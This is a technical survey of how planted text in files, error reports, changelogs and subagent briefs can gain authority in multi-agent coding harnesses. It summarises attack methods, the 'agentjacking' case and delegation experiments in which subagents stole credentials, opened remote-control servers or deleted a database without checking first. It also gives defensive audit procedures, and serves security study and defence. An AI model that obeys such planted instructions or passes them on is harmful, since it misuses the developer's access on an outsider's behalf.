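# Privilege escalation through tool outputs and subagent summaries in multi-agent coding systems

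## How coding agents tell instructions from data

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and checks the results, continuing until it finishes the task or gets stuck. It also reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as source files, documentation, web pages and bug reports, and some of it comes from strangers. This creates a security problem because the model receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel. Someone who can add a sentence to the data may be able to give the agent an instruction.

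In multi-agent systems, text can also lose its provenance, the record of who or what it originally came from, when one agent passes it to another. The second agent may then mistake a stranger's sentence for the user's request. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) named this problem instruction privilege escalation. It occurs when the software around a model presents text at a higher rank than the text had when it first came in.

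### Model, harness, tools and subagents

The language model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's context (all the text the model receives at a given step), runs its tools and enforces its permissions. A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for instance to open a file or run a command in a terminal. The harness runs the tool, adds the tool output to the context and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model writes a final answer.

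*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven relied mainly on a plain loop of this sort. The number of tools ranged from none to 37, but every agent that left the model any freedom of action let it read, search, edit and execute code. Execution is the main concern because a command can do whatever the account it runs under can do.

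Rombaut also found that delegation to other agents was emerging as a tool in its own right. The orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's request and hands out parts of it, and a subagent is an agent it starts for one of those parts. The brief is the task text the orchestrator gives a subagent, and the report is the summary or result the subagent returns. If a user wants to upgrade an old library, the orchestrator might start one subagent to read the library's release notes on the web and another to find every place where the code uses the library. Each subagent typically begins with a fresh context containing little besides its brief and returns a few paragraphs. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator sees only a subagent's account of the web page, and the subagents never see what the user wrote.

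### What the message roles authorise

The context is formatted as a conversation in which every message has a role. He et al. give a short example from Codex. The first message is a system message that describes the model as a coding agent sharing a workspace with the user. In a user message, the user then asks the model to run the project's test suite. The model responds with an assistant message that contains a command. The harness runs the command and returns a tool message showing that one test file has failed. In a second assistant message, the model starts looking for the cause.

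| Role | Who or what supplies the text | What it should authorise |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company that built the agent, or whoever configured it | Standing rules: the job, the limits, how to use the tools |
| User | The person with the task | The task, and the actions it plainly requires |
| Assistant | The model, at earlier steps | Nothing; it is a record of what the model wrote and did |
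| Tool | A program, such as a file reader, a terminal or a browser | Nothing by default; it is information for the task |

The model learns something about the code from the failed test in the example, but it doesn't receive a new task. If it then opens the test file, it does so because the user's request covers that step.

Three of these roles correspond to an instruction level, the rank at which the harness presents text to the model. Tool is the lowest level, followed by user and then system. Assistant messages have no level in this scheme. Companies' programming interfaces divide the roles slightly differently. OpenAI has a separate developer role for instructions from whoever builds an application on its models, and He and colleagues count it with the system level. Anthropic's interface delivers tool output inside a user message, but in a separately labeled block, so He and colleagues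 still place it at the tool level.

A role is only a label, however. Before the model runs, the interface flattens the messages into one long sequence and marks where each role begins. The model can identify roles only from these markers. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, the application, not the model, sets the role of every message. The user role there covers input from end users and is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A user label therefore shows that the application put the text in that slot, not that a user wrote it.

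### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Suppose the failing test's error output had included a sentence asking AI agents to do something unrelated to the tests. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material a model reads as data. Conventional software can often rule out the equivalent by design. A well-written program sends a database the query and the values separately, and the database never runs a value as a query. A language model has no such separation. It has learned from examples which text to act on, and it can get this wrong.

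In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to distinguish instructions from data. Under their instruction hierarchy, a model learns to rank instructions by source, with tool output at the bottom, and to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic now both publish similar rules.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in the version of October 27, 2025, ranks five sources of instructions. From highest to lowest, they are root rules, which nobody can override; system rules, which only OpenAI can set; the developer's instructions; the user's instructions; and guidelines, which give way to context. Assistant and tool messages have no authority, and neither do quoted text, file attachments or images in any message, whatever its role. If such material contains an instruction, the model should note that it is there but not carry it out.

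Coding work requires an exception to this rule. A user who asks for a new feature normally wants the agent to respect the project's README, its code comments and any AGENTS file (a file of directions that developers leave for coding agents), all of which can reach the model as tool output. OpenAI says that a request can delegate some authority to tool output, even implicitly, and that the model must judge how far the delegation goes. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. In the remaining cases it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently. Trust also depends on location. An AGENTS file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder,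 and a random web page deserves no trust.

The rule that tool output has no authority is a default, and exceptions depend on the agent's judgment. An attacker's best chance is therefore an instruction that looks like part of the task, such as a setup step in a README, where such steps belong.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, uses a looser ranking. Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model) and users. They get trust in roughly that order, though the order is not strict. The document calls tool results, documents and search results "conversational inputs", and Claude should take any instructions inside them into account as information, never as commands. Claude may still trust a well-established programming tool more than a dubious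 website.

Anthropic also addresses messages between agents. When Claude is an orchestrator, it acts as an operator or user for its subagents, so its briefs to them carry authority. It should treat the results they return as conversational inputs, which carry no such authority. Anthropic says explicitly that this depends on a party's role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is.

OpenAI's general rule has much the same effect. An instruction takes its authority from the message that contains it, so a brief that arrives as a plain user message has a user's authority, and a report that arrives as tool output has none. OpenAI also requires an agent that delegates work to make sure that its subagents, and their subagents in turn, stay within the limits the user agreed to.

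Both sets of rules make sense if the orchestrator passes on what the user wanted, because a subagent can't do its job unless it treats its brief as instructions. But if the orchestrator copies an instruction from a file into the brief, the subagent is right under these rules to follow it, even though the orchestrator should have ignored it. The role label doesn't show that the instruction was copied. OpenAI offers developers a partial remedy, which is to wrap untrusted material in a marked block or a structured format so that it has no authority even inside a user message. Whoever wraps the material must still know at that point which text came from an untrusted source.

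Some models do not always keep to the ranking, even when nobody has tampered with the labels. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect its rules. Better evidence comes from a baseline test that He and colleagues ran before they turned to escalation. They put hostile text in a project's README and tried to get six harnesses to carry out 13 harmful objectives, from stealing a key to deleting a database. They used three known attack methods, with ten attempts for each, and let the agents run commands without review. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Kimi with Kimi 3 carried out none of the 13 under any method. Qwen Code and OpenCode each carried out one, under a single method. Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview carried out seven under one method, four under another and three under the third.

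These are good results for most of the agents, but He and colleagues deliberately left the malicious code in plain, readable form, and the models often refused because they had read it and seen what it did. A real attacker would have no reason to leave the code readable, so the agents may refuse less often in practice.

### Authority and permission

"Privilege" has two meanings here. The first is the authority a piece of text has over what a model does, which depends on the text's instruction level. The second is permission, meaning what the agent's tools and credentials technically allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. It is easy to fix a problem with one and believe the other is fixed too.

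A text's authority and an agent's permissions vary independently. If a subagent can only read files in one folder, a hostile instruction at the system level, the highest level, could make it write a misleading report but could not make it delete anything. Hostile text at the tool level has no authority, but if it reaches an agent with an unrestricted terminal and the user's cloud credentials, only the model's judgment about what to obey protects those credentials. Instruction privilege escalation raises a text's authority without changing the agent's permissions. It does harm because those permissions are usually already broad.

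In computer security, the underlying pattern is called the "confused deputy", a term Norm Hardy used in 1988 for a program that misuses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a compiler on a shared computer may have permission to write to the machine's billing file, because it records charges there, while ordinary users do not. The compiler also lets each user choose a name for the output file. If a user gives the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrites the accounts. The compiler was allowed to write to that file and the user was allowed to choose a file name, but the compiler used its own permission to serve a request from a user who lacked that permission.

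A coding agent is a confused deputy of this kind. It runs with the developer's access but can be influenced by text from people who have no access. The compiler's problem can be fixed by checking each request against the rights of the person who made it. To do the same for an agent, the harness would need to know whose words led to a given command, which is hard to determine once a model has read many files and a brief from another model.

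### What the attacker can and cannot do

An attacker in this setting needs little access. He et al. assume an attacker who can write text or code that an agent will read and who knows how the harness assembles its contexts. In their experiments, the attacker's text or code is in repository files. In practice, anyone who can edit a web page the agent will visit or file an issue on a public project can do the same.

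The attacker does not control the user's request, the harness, the model, the developer's instructions or the permission settings. The attacker also has no account on the machine, never talks to the user and cannot trick the user into approving something. Every component is assumed to work as its makers intended, so finding no fault in any single part, including the model and the sandbox, does not show that the whole system is safe.

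A user who talks a model out of its safety rules is not an attacker in this sense, because they already have a user's authority. Someone who has stolen the developer's password is not one either, because they can give the agent orders directly.

### The agentjacking case

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security published an attack on coding agents that used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Many developers connect Sentry to their coding agent as a tool so that they can ask the agent to fix the reported errors. But Sentry has to accept reports from software running in strangers' browsers, so a stranger can submit a false one. According to *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026), the planted text reached the agent in the same form as Sentry's own repair advice. The agent followed it and ran the attacker's code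 with the developer's full privileges.

The tool output did not separate Sentry's own text from an outsider's. Both arrived in one block, under one label, from a tool that the developer had chosen to trust. Muncaster adds that agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This is not very surprising, since nothing in the model's input showed which part of the data was untrusted.

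Published figures on the attack variously count agents, targets and companies, so they are not directly comparable. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors "in controlled testing". Muncaster reports more than 100 real-world targets and an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports more than 100 companies whose assistants ran Tenet's test code. The figure of 2,388 is even weaker evidence of exposure, because it counts organisations whose Sentry projects would accept a planted error, whether or not they had an agent reading those errors. All the figures come from Tenet, which specialises in agent security and has released a tool against this attack.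 The claim that the attack works seems well supported, because Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem on June 3, but the 85% success rate is much less certain.

It also seems inconsistent with the near-zero results that He and colleagues got from most agents with hostile README files. The most likely explanation is that the attacks were disguised differently. In He and colleagues' tests, the agents could read the harmful code and had no special reason to trust the file that pointed to it, whereas Tenet's planted errors looked like routine advice from a tool that the user had just asked the agent to follow. Following that advice was close to correct behaviour by OpenAI's test of what the user "clearly intended".

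Tenet's attack needed only one agent, which acted on the planted text with the developer's permissions. The text entered as tool output and remained at that instruction level. If an orchestrator had copied the same advice into a brief, the subagent would have received it as a message from the user.

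## Mapping where text can gain authority

An audit of a multi-agent system starts by mapping every place where the harness carries text from one model context into another. An orchestrator creates one such crossing when it copies a planted error report into a brief. Reports, conversation summaries, saved goals and project instruction files create others. At each crossing, the auditor needs to know what level of authority the text had when it first entered the system, what level it has on arrival, and what the agent reading it can do.

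### The definition of escalation

He and colleagues define escalation precisely enough to check for it at each crossing. They order the three instruction levels as tool < user < system-effective, where "system-effective" is their term for the system level, including the standing instructions of a custom subagent. Text at this level can constrain a user's task but not necessarily override the harness's core system prompt, and two pieces of system-effective text may carry different weight.

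Take a piece of text c. Its origin level, P(c), is the level at which c first enters the agent, and this never changes. Each time the harness builds a new context that contains c, it assigns a level afresh. In slightly simplified notation, P_har(c, k) is the level after the kth such step, and instruction privilege escalation has occurred when

P_har(c, k) > P(c)

When an agent opens a README with its file-reading tool, every sentence in the file has P(c) = tool. If the harness later delivers one of those sentences to a subagent as a user message, that is tool-to-user escalation. If the sentence ends up in a custom subagent's system prompt, that is tool-to-system escalation.

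The inequality compares only authority levels, so it can hold when nothing bad has happened. An orchestrator that reads a version number in a file and repeats it in a brief has raised that number from tool-level to user-level authority, and delegation would hardly work without this. Harm occurs only if the subagent also acts on the text and has permissions that allow the damage.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, measured this gap in 12 harnesses. They found 1,761 candidate routes by which text could move to a higher level, a wider scope or both. Scope means whether the text reaches one session, one project or all of a user's projects. With GPT-5.5 as the model, a harmless test instruction reached its destination on 1,315 routes, and the agent then acted on it in 1,034 of those cases. On the other 281 routes, the text gained authority or reach without the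 expected effect. Those routes still belong on the map because the result depends on the model, the task and the wording.

The definition does not account for who wrote the text. In the version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues examined, the harness ran several Git commands at start-up and put the results, including the five most recent commit messages, into its system-level context. A stranger's commit message could therefore enter at the highest level. Because its level could not rise any further, the inequality could never hold, and an auditor who recorded only escalations would miss it. The map has to show who can write each piece of text as well as where its level changes.

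### How model APIs represent the levels

He and colleagues match the message types of four programming interfaces (APIs) to the levels as follows.

| API | System-effective | User | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | System and developer messages | User messages | Tool messages |
| OpenAI Responses | System and developer messages | User messages | `function_call_output` items |
| Anthropic Messages | System instructions | Ordinary content in user messages | `tool_result` blocks inside user messages |
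| Google Gemini Interactions | `system_instruction` | `user_input` | `function_result` items |

An auditor who reads only a message's role field will mistake Anthropic's tool output for user text. Li and colleagues note that another Google interface, generateContent, also typically puts tool output inside user messages. This mistake can hide an escalation, because a brief that repeats the tool output won't appear to raise its authority if the auditor has already classed it as user-level text.

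The ordering is partly the researchers' own construction, because only OpenAI ranks the roles explicitly. Anthropic's documentation gives system instructions precedence over conflicting user instructions and tells developers to keep untrusted content in tool results. For Google, Li and colleagues rely on a model card and a research paper about how the company trained Gemini. Only testing can show how much a rise in level changes a particular model's behaviour.

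### Why a file name does not settle the level

Harnesses load AGENTS.md and similar files without being asked, but not all at the same level.

| File | Harness | Level when the harness loads it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Codex | User |
| AGENTS.md | Kimi, OpenCode | System-effective |
| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code | User |
| QWEN.md | Qwen Code | System-effective |
| GEMINI.md | Gemini CLI | User or system-effective; findings differ |

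The two teams agree on every row but the last. He and colleagues place GEMINI.md at the user level in version 0.50.0 of Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues examined a preliminary build of version 0.39.0 and found the project's GEMINI.md normally at the system level, but at the user level in one loading mode. Both may be right about the software they tested. They also differ over the names and descriptions of skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. He and colleagues list these as system-effective, while Li and colleagues found them at the user level in Claude Code and Qwen Code.

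One file can serve several harnesses. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, found 2,388 with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md in the top folder. In 1,540 of those, CLAUDE.md deferred to AGENTS.md. OpenCode would load the shared text at the system-effective level. In Claude Code, the level depends on how the two files are connected. An import brings the text in at the user level along with CLAUDE.md. A plain link leaves the agent to open the file with a tool, so the text enters at the tool level.

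Settings and timing also affect which text gains authority. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code load AGENTS.md by default only if they find no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. Adding a private CLAUDE.local.md therefore turns AGENTS.md into an ordinary file without warning. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, describes harnesses that wait to load an instruction file until the agent reads something in the same part of the project. One of them, Hermes Agent, appends instruction files from subfolders to tool results.

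### How to establish the level

He and colleagues derived their levels from captured model requests, session histories, the source code that assembles prompts, and tests of the harness. None is enough alone. Source code shows paths that a given run may never take. A captured request shows what the harness sent, but only for one version, one configuration and one task. A session history is easier to get, but the harness may store a conversation in a different form from the one it sends.

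The harness's own prompt is weaker evidence than any of these. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a prompt that describes the contents of AGENTS.md as "included with the developer message". That description may be wrong or out of date, and a captured request would show whether the contents are actually there.

Li and colleagues combined code reading with captured requests, and an auditor can adapt their method:

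1. Record the harness version, the settings and the model. Rombaut tied each claim about a harness to a fixed version of the code, a file path and line numbers, so that other people could check it.
2. Read the code that builds contexts and list every source of text. Include briefs, reports, summaries, saved goals, scheduled tasks and information about the environment, such as folder names.
3. Plant a different random canary in each source and run the harness on a harmless task.
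4. Capture the requests for the orchestrator and for every subagent. Find each canary and note the type of message or block that contains it.
5. Launch the harness twice in the project and once in a different folder. A canary that appears all three times has user-wide scope, one that appears only in the project's two launches has project scope, and one that appears only in the first launch belongs to that session.
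6. Wherever a canary turns up, list the tools and credentials of the agent that received it.

Li and colleagues identified 463 possible sources of text in the 12 harnesses and confirmed 282 of them in running software. Of the confirmed sources, 183 entered at the system level. To check the automated code reading, the team also spent 40 hours cataloguing Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. The automated reading had found 28 of 30 sources in Codex and 38 of 42 in Gemini CLI. Because vendors rarely document these sources, the team wants each vendor to publish a "context manifest" listing what its harness loads, when, and at what level.

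In multi-agent systems, some of the places where text can gain authority are easy to overlook. When Kimi CLI starts its built-in exploration subagent, it adds recent commit messages and branch information to the subagent's context at the user level, so the subagent reads text that the orchestrator never put in the brief. Saved goals and scheduled tasks also return as user messages in most of the harnesses that He and colleagues examined. Some harnesses let the agent create these goals and tasks, so text from a file can reach the user level, while others let only the user create them. The map should list a permission reviewer separately because it may see a different version of the conversation from the working agent.

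Captured requests have limits as well. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex now compacts long conversations through an OpenAI service that returns an encrypted item. An auditor can see the item in later requests but can't read it. OpenAI's server also supplies the system message, so a request captured on the user's machine does not contain the whole prompt. In both cases the auditor has to test the agent's behaviour instead, for example by checking whether it still acts on a canary after compaction.

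### A changelog line traced through five steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a third-party library that a project depends on. The library's changelog contains a canary instruction for coding agents to create an empty marker file with a random name. The file does no damage, and its name identifies the changelog as the source of the instruction.

An attacker could realistically use this route. Dabirsiaghi (2026) points out in *Compaction Laundering* that any package author can supply such text, even if the project uses the package only indirectly. Security tools check a dependency's code for tampering and known flaws, but according to Dabirsiaghi, none reads its documentation.

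In this example, the harness delivers briefs and compaction summaries as user messages, and reports as tool output. It loads AGENTS.md at the system-effective level, as OpenCode does. The orchestrator reads the changelog and hands the update to a subagent. After the subagent reports back, the conversation grows long enough for compaction, and the orchestrator then saves some notes on the update in AGENTS.md. The table shows the worst case, in which the models repeat the canary line at every step without saying where they found it, though a model could drop the line at any point.

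| Step | Origin of the text | Assigned level | Permissions of the reader | Does provenance survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File read | Changelog, written by an outsider | Tool | Orchestrator: read and edit files, run commands | Yes; the tool call names the file |
| Brief | Orchestrator, copying the changelog | User | Subagent: edit project files, run tests | No; the line looks like part of the user's task |
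| Report | Subagent, repeating its brief | Tool | Orchestrator: as before | In part; the result names the subagent but not the changelog |
| Compaction | Summary of the conversation | User | Orchestrator: as before | No; the summary does not say which document held the line |
| Standing configuration | AGENTS.md, edited by the orchestrator | System-effective | Agents in later sessions: whatever the user allows them | No; the line looks like a project rule |

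In the notation of He and colleagues, P(c) = tool throughout, but the assigned level is tool in the changelog, user in the brief, tool in the report, user after compaction and system-effective in the next session. It therefore exceeds P(c) at three of the five steps. An auditor has to check every step, because comparing only the changelog and the report would show tool-level text in both and miss the user-level brief between them.

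The entry in the compaction row varies by harness. The summary formats that Dabirsiaghi studied have no field for where text came from, so a note from a README can look the same as a note from the user. Some harnesses also flatten the message roles into plain text before summarising. Others keep the roles, and their summaries can record that a request came from a document. This preserves some provenance, even though the summary returns as a user message.

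The permissions column shows how much a rise in level could matter. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that gives each subagent only the tools its role needs, so a subagent that explores code cannot write files. If such a subagent received the brief in the example, it could not create the marker file, but it could still pass the line on in its report. Permissions also have to be listed for each tool. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers the harness's own command tool but not tools from outside servers.

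*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that is useful for the last row, between permission to store a piece of text and permission for it to influence a later decision. The orchestrator may have good reason to keep notes on the changelog, but in this example saving them in AGENTS.md also turns them into standing instructions, because the harness gives everything in that file the same level of authority.

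### Three outcomes to keep apart

If the marker file appears, it matters which agent created it and what level of authority that agent had assigned to the request. If the orchestrator created it straight after opening the changelog, this is ordinary prompt injection, in which the model obeys text that it has assigned no authority. The assigned level equals P(c), so escalation does not explain the file's creation, and a perfect record of provenance in the briefs would not have prevented it. The agentjacking attack through Sentry was of this kind.

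The orchestrator may instead have copied the request into the brief without following it, and the subagent then acted on it. A rise in authority could explain this, but the order of events does not prove it, because the subagent might also have obeyed the line if it had read it in the changelog. To find out, the auditor gives the same model the line once as tool output and once as a user message, keeping everything else the same. In a comparison of this kind by He and colleagues, Codex refused a request it read in a file but carried it out when it came as a brief.

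A false statement can also do damage without any instruction. Suppose a changelog contains the false claim that the new version still accepts the old settings format. The orchestrator believes this and leaves the settings alone, so the update breaks the program. The orchestrator was right to treat tool output as information, but the information was wrong. A rise in authority level does not explain the original mistake, though it may make a subagent less likely to question the claim once it appears in a brief.

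The boundary is less clear when the orchestrator turns the false statement into an order, for example by telling the subagent not to touch the settings files. Nobody outside the system wrote that order, so no instruction has risen in level, but an outsider's text led to it. Chen and colleagues describe chains in which an observation becomes evidence and then an instruction, and they recommend identifying the exact step where the text's role changed. Here, it changed when the orchestrator wrote the brief. The map should record the false claim as the origin and the order as the orchestrator's own, because a search for copied instructions would find nothing.

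## Checking what a subagent is told

An orchestrator delegates by calling a tool with the brief as one of its inputs, and the harness delivers the brief to the subagent as a user message. The message doesn't show which sentences come from the user's request, which come from the orchestrator's own plan, and which come from a file or web page. An orchestrator that would refuse to run a suspicious program itself may still delegate the job to another agent.

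### One request, two decisions

He et al. demonstrate this with two runs in Codex, in which the agent used GPT-5.5 and acted without review. A repository contained instructions to launch a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine.

In the first run, the agent found the request in a file, read the server's code, recognised what it did and refused to start the server. In the second, the repository text included an instruction to delegate the job. The agent delegated it, Codex delivered the brief as a user message, and the subagent started the server.

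He and colleagues attribute the opposite decisions to the change of message type, but the runs also differed in what the model had read. The agent that refused had inspected the server's code, while the subagent said it would run the script directly and apparently never read it. The subagent might also have refused if it had read the script.

### Delegation in six harnesses

The main experiment tested the same path in six harnesses. In each run, the agent had to set up and launch a small to-do application from a repository containing hostile text and code. Of the 13 harmful objectives, four were to steal data or credentials, three to tamper with the machine's software or network settings, four to destroy or misuse its resources, and two to give an outsider remote control. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts at each.

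The table compares the results with the earlier baseline tests, in which a README contained a request for the agent to run the harmful code itself. All the figures are for agents that ran commands without review.

| Harness and version | Model | Best baseline method | Delegation | Success per attempt | Success once escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.210 | Opus 4.8 | 0/13 | 13/13 | 31.7% | 100% |
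| Codex 0.138.0 | GPT-5.5 | 0/13 | 13/13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7/13 | 13/13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code 0.21.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | 1/13 | 13/13 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Kimi 0.36.0 | Kimi 3 | 0/13 | 13/13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| OpenCode 1.18.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1/13 | 13/13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |

The baselines allowed three times as many attempts for each objective, so extra attempts do not explain the advantage of delegation. The three harnesses that offer a permission reviewer also reached 13 of 13 with the reviewer switched on.

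Most of the failed attempts ended before the hostile task reached a subagent as a user message. The averages imply about 134 attempts in total, with each series ending at its first success. In about 53 of these, the task never reached a subagent this way. In the other 81 it did, and the attack then failed only three times. Claude Code accounts for more than half of the early failures. About 28 of its 41 attempts ended before escalation, but its subagents carried out all 13 of the tasks that reached them, so its low success rate per attempt does not show that its subagents were more careful.

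A few subagents in Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI inspected the script and asked for confirmation. One Claude Code subagent ran a script that deleted the application's database, and only then warned that the data was gone and asked whether that was intended.

### How much the role label explains

These results are strong evidence that delegation can turn a refused task into a completed one, but weaker evidence that the user label is the reason, because delegation also changed several other things.

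The subagent had a fresh context, so it saw neither the user's request nor the files that might have made the task look suspicious. An orchestrator's brief can also be a plain request with nothing forged in it, whereas the baselines used known attack methods, including forged reasoning and fake role markers, which the models often recognised as attacks. The researchers used less direct text to prompt the delegation in Claude Code than in the other five harnesses.

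If the wording is left aside, two of these differences form a grid, and the experiment filled only two of its four cells:

| | Task arrives as tool output | Task arrives as a user message |
|---|---|---|
| With the orchestrator's context | Baseline tests | Not tested |
| In a fresh context | Not tested | Delegation tests |

The bottom row would isolate the effect of the label. An auditor can fill it in by giving a model an identical brief in two fresh contexts with the same system prompt, tools and permissions. Both contexts open with the same neutral user request and a call to read a file. In one, the file contains the brief, while in the other it contains harmless text of similar length and the brief follows as a user message. The opening request must not tell the model to do what the file says, because that would give the file some of the user's authority.

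If the model acts on the brief more often in the second context, the label is the likely cause. Repeating both versions with the orchestrator's context added would show how much the missing context matters. The auditor should also record whether the model opened any script before running it, since that may explain why the two Codex runs differed.

*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports the closest published test. Ten open-weight models received identical hostile instructions in a user message or in tool output, with the same tools and scoring. Five of the models came from developers who advertise tool or agent use as a main aim of training. These five complied 6.7% of the time when the instruction was in tool output, 19.4 percentage points less often than when it was in a user message. The other five complied 16.7% of the time with instructions in tool output, 26.7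 points less often than with those in user messages. These figures imply compliance rates of roughly 26% and 43% for user messages.

The label therefore had a real effect in those models, but a much smaller one than the jump from almost no successes to almost no failures in the delegation experiment. The comparison is rough because Syed and Yasaei tested only older, open models, and their 24 tool-output cases were single exchanges with no system prompt or delegation.

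Their study also shows why both versions of the control need the same tools. Across all 98 of their cases, Qwen3 Next 80B followed 16.0% of the hostile instructions in user messages when it had no tools and 83.7% when it had them, so a comparison that changed the tools along with the label would have been badly misleading. Moving instructions to a higher level did not always increase compliance. With tools available, the two groups followed 52.5% and 77.7% of instructions in user messages, but only 49.7% and 56.5% when Syed and Yasaei moved the same text into the system message.

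An older experiment suggests that context and wording also matter. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models from mid-2025 or earlier install malware. Asking directly worked on 17 models, hiding the request in a retrieved document worked on 15, and having another agent pass it on worked on all 18. They counted a model as vulnerable if at least one of up to 18 runs worked. Llama 4 refused the direct request but complied when it came from another agent. The direct request already had a user's authority, so promotion to the user level cannot explain the change. The agent that complied had received the command without the persuasive text around it, and its only job was to execute what it was given.

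Two other papers add to this mixed evidence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested hostile text containing a false statement of its own role. Presenting the text as a user message multiplied the odds of success by about 2.3, while presenting it as tool data roughly halved them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested ordinary instructions about how to carry out a task and found that an instruction's position accounted for about 9% of the variation in compliance, while its content mattered about four times as much.

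The label probably contributes to the failures in delegation, but nobody has measured by how much in current coding agents. If the label causes most of these failures, marking copied text as untrusted inside the brief should restore much of the model's caution. If the missing context matters more, the subagent also needs to see the user's request and the source of each step. Until someone runs the control, it makes sense to supply both the marking and the context.

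### What a subagent inherits

The brief is not always the only text that passes down. Some harnesses also copy part or all of the parent's memory into the new subagent, including its conversation and stored notes. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, describe three modes of memory inheritance and a limit for each. If *a* is the parent, *b* the subagent and m(x) the memory that agent x can access, the limits are:

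- Full inheritance: m(b) ⊆ m(a). The subagent may receive anything in the parent's memory.
- Partial inheritance: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is the part of its memory that the parent selects for this subagent.
- No inheritance: m(b) = ∅. The subagent starts with none of the parent's memory.

They add two more invariants, meaning rules that a secure system must never break. The first covers resources such as tools and outside services:

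Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here ρ(b) is the subagent's role and τ gives the resources that role needs. A subagent that searches code, for example, should not be able to send email. Under the other invariant, an agent may stop another agent only if it has permission to stop agents and is either that agent's direct parent or the main agent.

Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls one agent and ask how far the damage can spread. They built four demonstrations on version 3.13 of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, using mostly default settings but with command-line access switched on.

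In the memory test, the researchers gave the main agent a rule to read a certain shared file and report its contents whenever it saw a particular keyword. They then had it start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they used the keyword with the subagent, it read the file and reported its contents. The subagent's own instructions had never mentioned the file, so an auditor who checked only those instructions would have found nothing wrong.

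The rule in this test came from the main agent's user, not from tool output, so the test shows inheritance without any rise in instruction level. If a harness copies a conversation with its message roles intact, a hostile line from a file spreads to more agents but may keep its tool label in the subagent's context. A brief, by contrast, raises the line's authority.

In the resource test, a subagent started on an unrelated task and was then told to run a disguised program and set that program to launch at every login. OpenClaw allowed every step. By default, it gave subagents every available tool except four for managing sessions, whatever their role. In the termination test, one subagent stopped another subagent of the same parent only because it was told to.

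In the fourth test, the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe while a subagent was changing its contents, and the outdated record stayed in place. Cai and colleagues conclude more broadly that a running subagent may keep following a hostile instruction after its parent has found and removed it. The test does not examine this directly, because it involves a changed file rather than a withdrawn instruction, but the concern is reasonable for any harness that copies memory once and never updates the copy.

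The team repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. They report that the same problems occurred with all five, but give no attempt counts or success rates. The result supports their view that the weaknesses lie in the harness, but it does not show how often the attacks would work.

Two other harnesses, Agent Zero and Hermes, had fewer of these problems. Their subagents start from a prompt written for their role instead of a copy of the parent's conversation, and neither harness offers the long-running subagents used in the termination test. However, neither enforces tool limits by role. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results more to missing features than to deliberate security design, so an upgrade that adds those features could introduce the same problems.

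### Inspecting a brief

An auditor should begin with the captured request that opened the subagent's context, because the orchestrator's record shows the brief it wrote but not what the harness added. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, most subagents also receive the CLAUDE.md files and a snapshot of the project's Git status, but the built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without them.

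The auditor then has to trace every instruction in the context to its origin. In the hostile changelog example, the brief might tell the subagent to change the library's version number, run the tests and create a marker file. The user's request to update the library covers the first two steps, but the third comes only from the changelog. The auditor has to check whether the user's task requires each step, because a text search may miss an instruction that the orchestrator rephrased.

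Some instructions can't be judged from the brief alone. In the delegation experiment by He and colleagues, the harmful code was in separate files, and a brief that named one of them could look like an ordinary setup step. If a brief includes an instruction to run a script, the auditor should read the script too.

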